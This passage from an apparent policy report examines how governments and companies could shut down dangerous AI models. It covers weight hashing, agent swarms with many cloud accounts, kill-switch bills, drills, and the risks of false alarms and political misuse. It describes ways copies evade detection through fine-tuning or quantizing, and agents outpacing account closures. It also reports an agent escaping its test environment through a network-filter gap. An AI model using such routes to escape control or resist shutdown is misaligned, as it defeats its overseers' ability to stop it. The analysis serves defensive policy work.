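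Companies could share hashes of the model's weights, much as GIFCT members share hashes of attack footage. A hub could then detect an exact copy immediately, even under another name. But an ordinary file hash changes completely when someone alters even one number, so a user could escape detection by fine-tuning or quantizing the model. GIFCT's systems are more forgiving because they can group images that people would see as nearly identical.

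Hashes would not help with copies in cloud customers' private files, which providers are usually not allowed to search. Copies on people's own machines, including any saved before the emergency, would be entirely out of providers' reach.

### AI agents with many accounts

An AI agent can carry out a long series of tasks without a person approving each one. If a group of agents opened accounts with cloud providers, email services and payment firms, and used each account to get more computing power, each company might see only a small, new customer.

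How quickly intermediaries could stop a group of AI agents depends mostly on where the model behind the agents runs. If the agents send requests to a model on an AI company's servers, that company can stop all of them by refusing the requests, even if nobody has found their other accounts. It can look for shared API keys, shared payment details or similar instructions, and cut off the group within minutes. If it can't distinguish the agents' requests from those of other customers, it may have to take the whole model offline.

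If the agents run on copied weights, companies have to find each server separately. They might recognise a group from shared internet addresses or payments between accounts, but only by comparing records with one another. They would also have to close accounts faster than the agents opened them. Suppose the agents start with 50 accounts and open six more each hour, while companies close two. After six hours, the agents have 74. If identity checks slowed the agents to one new account an hour, and shared records let companies close ten an hour, agents starting with 50 accounts would lose them all in less than six hours.

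In 2023, Egan and Heim described a model that might behave like a computer worm and seek computing power to copy itself. They recommended that cloud providers verify that customers are legitimate legal entities. Such checks would stop an agent that invented a company, but not one using a stolen account. OpenAI's agent in September needed no account of its own to leave its test environment, because it found a gap in the network filter.

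A payment firm could freeze the agents' money to stop them from renting more servers. This would not affect servers abroad or undo any harm the agents had already done. Even after closing every account it knew about, a company would need to watch for new ones opened in the same way.

### Preparing before a crisis

The most detailed American proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, applies to the AI companies themselves. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to take any of these steps after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for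 AI* (2026).

The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists incidents that could lead to an order, including a loss of control, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill would therefore be most useful for a large company's own model. A developer that gives its weights away might earn too little from them to be covered, and a flaw that testers found before it hurt anyone might not count as an incident.

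Under a proposed bipartisan bill, a company could owe up to $2 million a day for lacking the required kill switch and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A daily penalty would punish a company that refused for a week, but it gives a weak incentive to complete a shutdown in one hour instead of 20.

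Senator John Kennedy's rival bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would leave AI companies in control of the kill switch. Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. That month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most powerful models and check regularly that it works, according to Stan. These checks could be valuable, since OpenAI did not find out that its automatic stop was not working until it needed it.

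GIFCT uses drills to test coordination as well as technology. In the first half of 2022 it ran two exercises, one on its communications and the other on how a response might affect people's human rights. It also holds a debrief after each use of its highest-level protocol. In a similar AI exercise, a cloud provider could try to find a fictional laboratory that buys computing through a reseller, while a model hub looks for modified copies of the laboratory's model.

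The FBI's system is the natural model for round-the-clock contacts. Each large intermediary could name someone reachable at any hour with the authority to suspend an account. Contacts alone would not be enough without prior agreement on when to act. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about its planned release before June's shutdown, and that officials did not object. The two sides could have used that time to agree on what would justify withdrawing the model.

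Officials could also draft orders for the most likely emergencies, leaving blanks for the names and dates. They could decide in advance whether an order would cover modified versions of a model and how a hospital could apply for a licence. GitHub might not have removed the Tornado Cash code if officials had already published an answer on whether the sanctions covered it.

Egan and Heim's proposal that cloud providers verify their customers would give the providers better records to search. Protecting companies that act in good faith would help those that had to act before they had complete information. A government that offered this protection could also compensate lawful customers whom the companies cut off by mistake. Otherwise, those customers would bear the losses themselves.

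The table shows how much each measure might help in the four cases.

| Measure | US company's own model | Developer behind resellers | Copied open weights | Agents with many accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-the-clock contacts | Could save hours | Save time at the provider, but perhaps not at the reseller | Stop new downloads sooner | Save time at every company involved |
| Drafted orders | Reduce legal work | Make clear who must search resellers' accounts | Settle which versions count | Help if officials can describe the agents' accounts |
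| Drills | Show whether the switch works | Show whether providers can find one customer | Make removal from hubs faster | Test whether companies can compare records |
| Verified customers | Little effect | Could save days | No effect on private computers | Slow the opening of new accounts |
| Good-faith protection | Encourages early action | Encourages a temporary block while the provider checks | Encourages removal, including of lawful versions | Encourages closing suspicious accounts, including lawful ones |

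### The case against faster shutdowns

False alarms become more common and do more harm as companies make shutdowns easier. Suppose monitoring software checks 100,000 jobs a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000. It would halt ten harmless jobs a day, or 3,650 for each real emergency if there were one a year. In a research laboratory, somebody can check each job and restart it. OpenAI's system refuses requests by default if Control Room fails. This is sensible for research, but a hospital that depended on the system would lose service.

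This suggests halting single jobs or accounts automatically, but requiring a person to approve shutting down a whole model. The June order illustrates the risk of false alarms. Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. If she was right, the government took away a useful tool for almost three weeks because it answered such questions. False alarms would matter less with copied weights, since people who already had the model could keep using it.

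The government could also use a shutdown system for political purposes. It has already used banks and technology companies against judges of the International Criminal Court. Four days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, Heath (2026) argued in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that a June executive order on AI relied on broad discretion and was meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. After the letter, one person told Axios the government had created a "de-facto licensing regime". An administration official said any model at least as capable as Mythos would need to go through the administration.

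The risk of misuse is greatest for a US company's own model, because a shutdown works so well there. A president could threaten a developer with the loss of its main product and win concessions before any court got involved. Orders drafted in advance would make this easier unless they also required officials to give reasons and set an expiry date. If the orders expired automatically after a short period, perhaps 72 hours, the government would have time to investigate but would have to justify a longer ban.

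Private companies would gain power too. Amazon sells Anthropic's models but also develops its own, and a cloud company in that position might report a danger for good reasons or for commercial ones. If providers shared lists of suspicious customers, several of them could rely on the same mistake and do lasting damage. The risk is greater with AI agents, because many lawful businesses now automate their work and would also have groups of similar accounts that could look suspicious. Providers would need to tell customers why they had lost service and correct errors quickly.

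Faster enforcement in the United States might also push customers abroad. The international network of hotlines that report child sexual abuse images suggests how much foreign cooperation matters. Woolfe (2026), in *Opening from the Executive Director*, reports that removing the images takes an average of 1.4 days in countries inside the network and 41 days in countries outside it. Countries outside the network may also have weaker laws or police, so the network probably does not explain the whole difference.

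A foreign developer would gain the most from moving, because it could rent from providers that are not subject to US orders. Finding thousands of suitable chips could still take months, so a shutdown might delay its training even if it had saved its checkpoint. But an agent that needs one server could move in minutes, and a copied open-weight model may already be running in another country when the order arrives.
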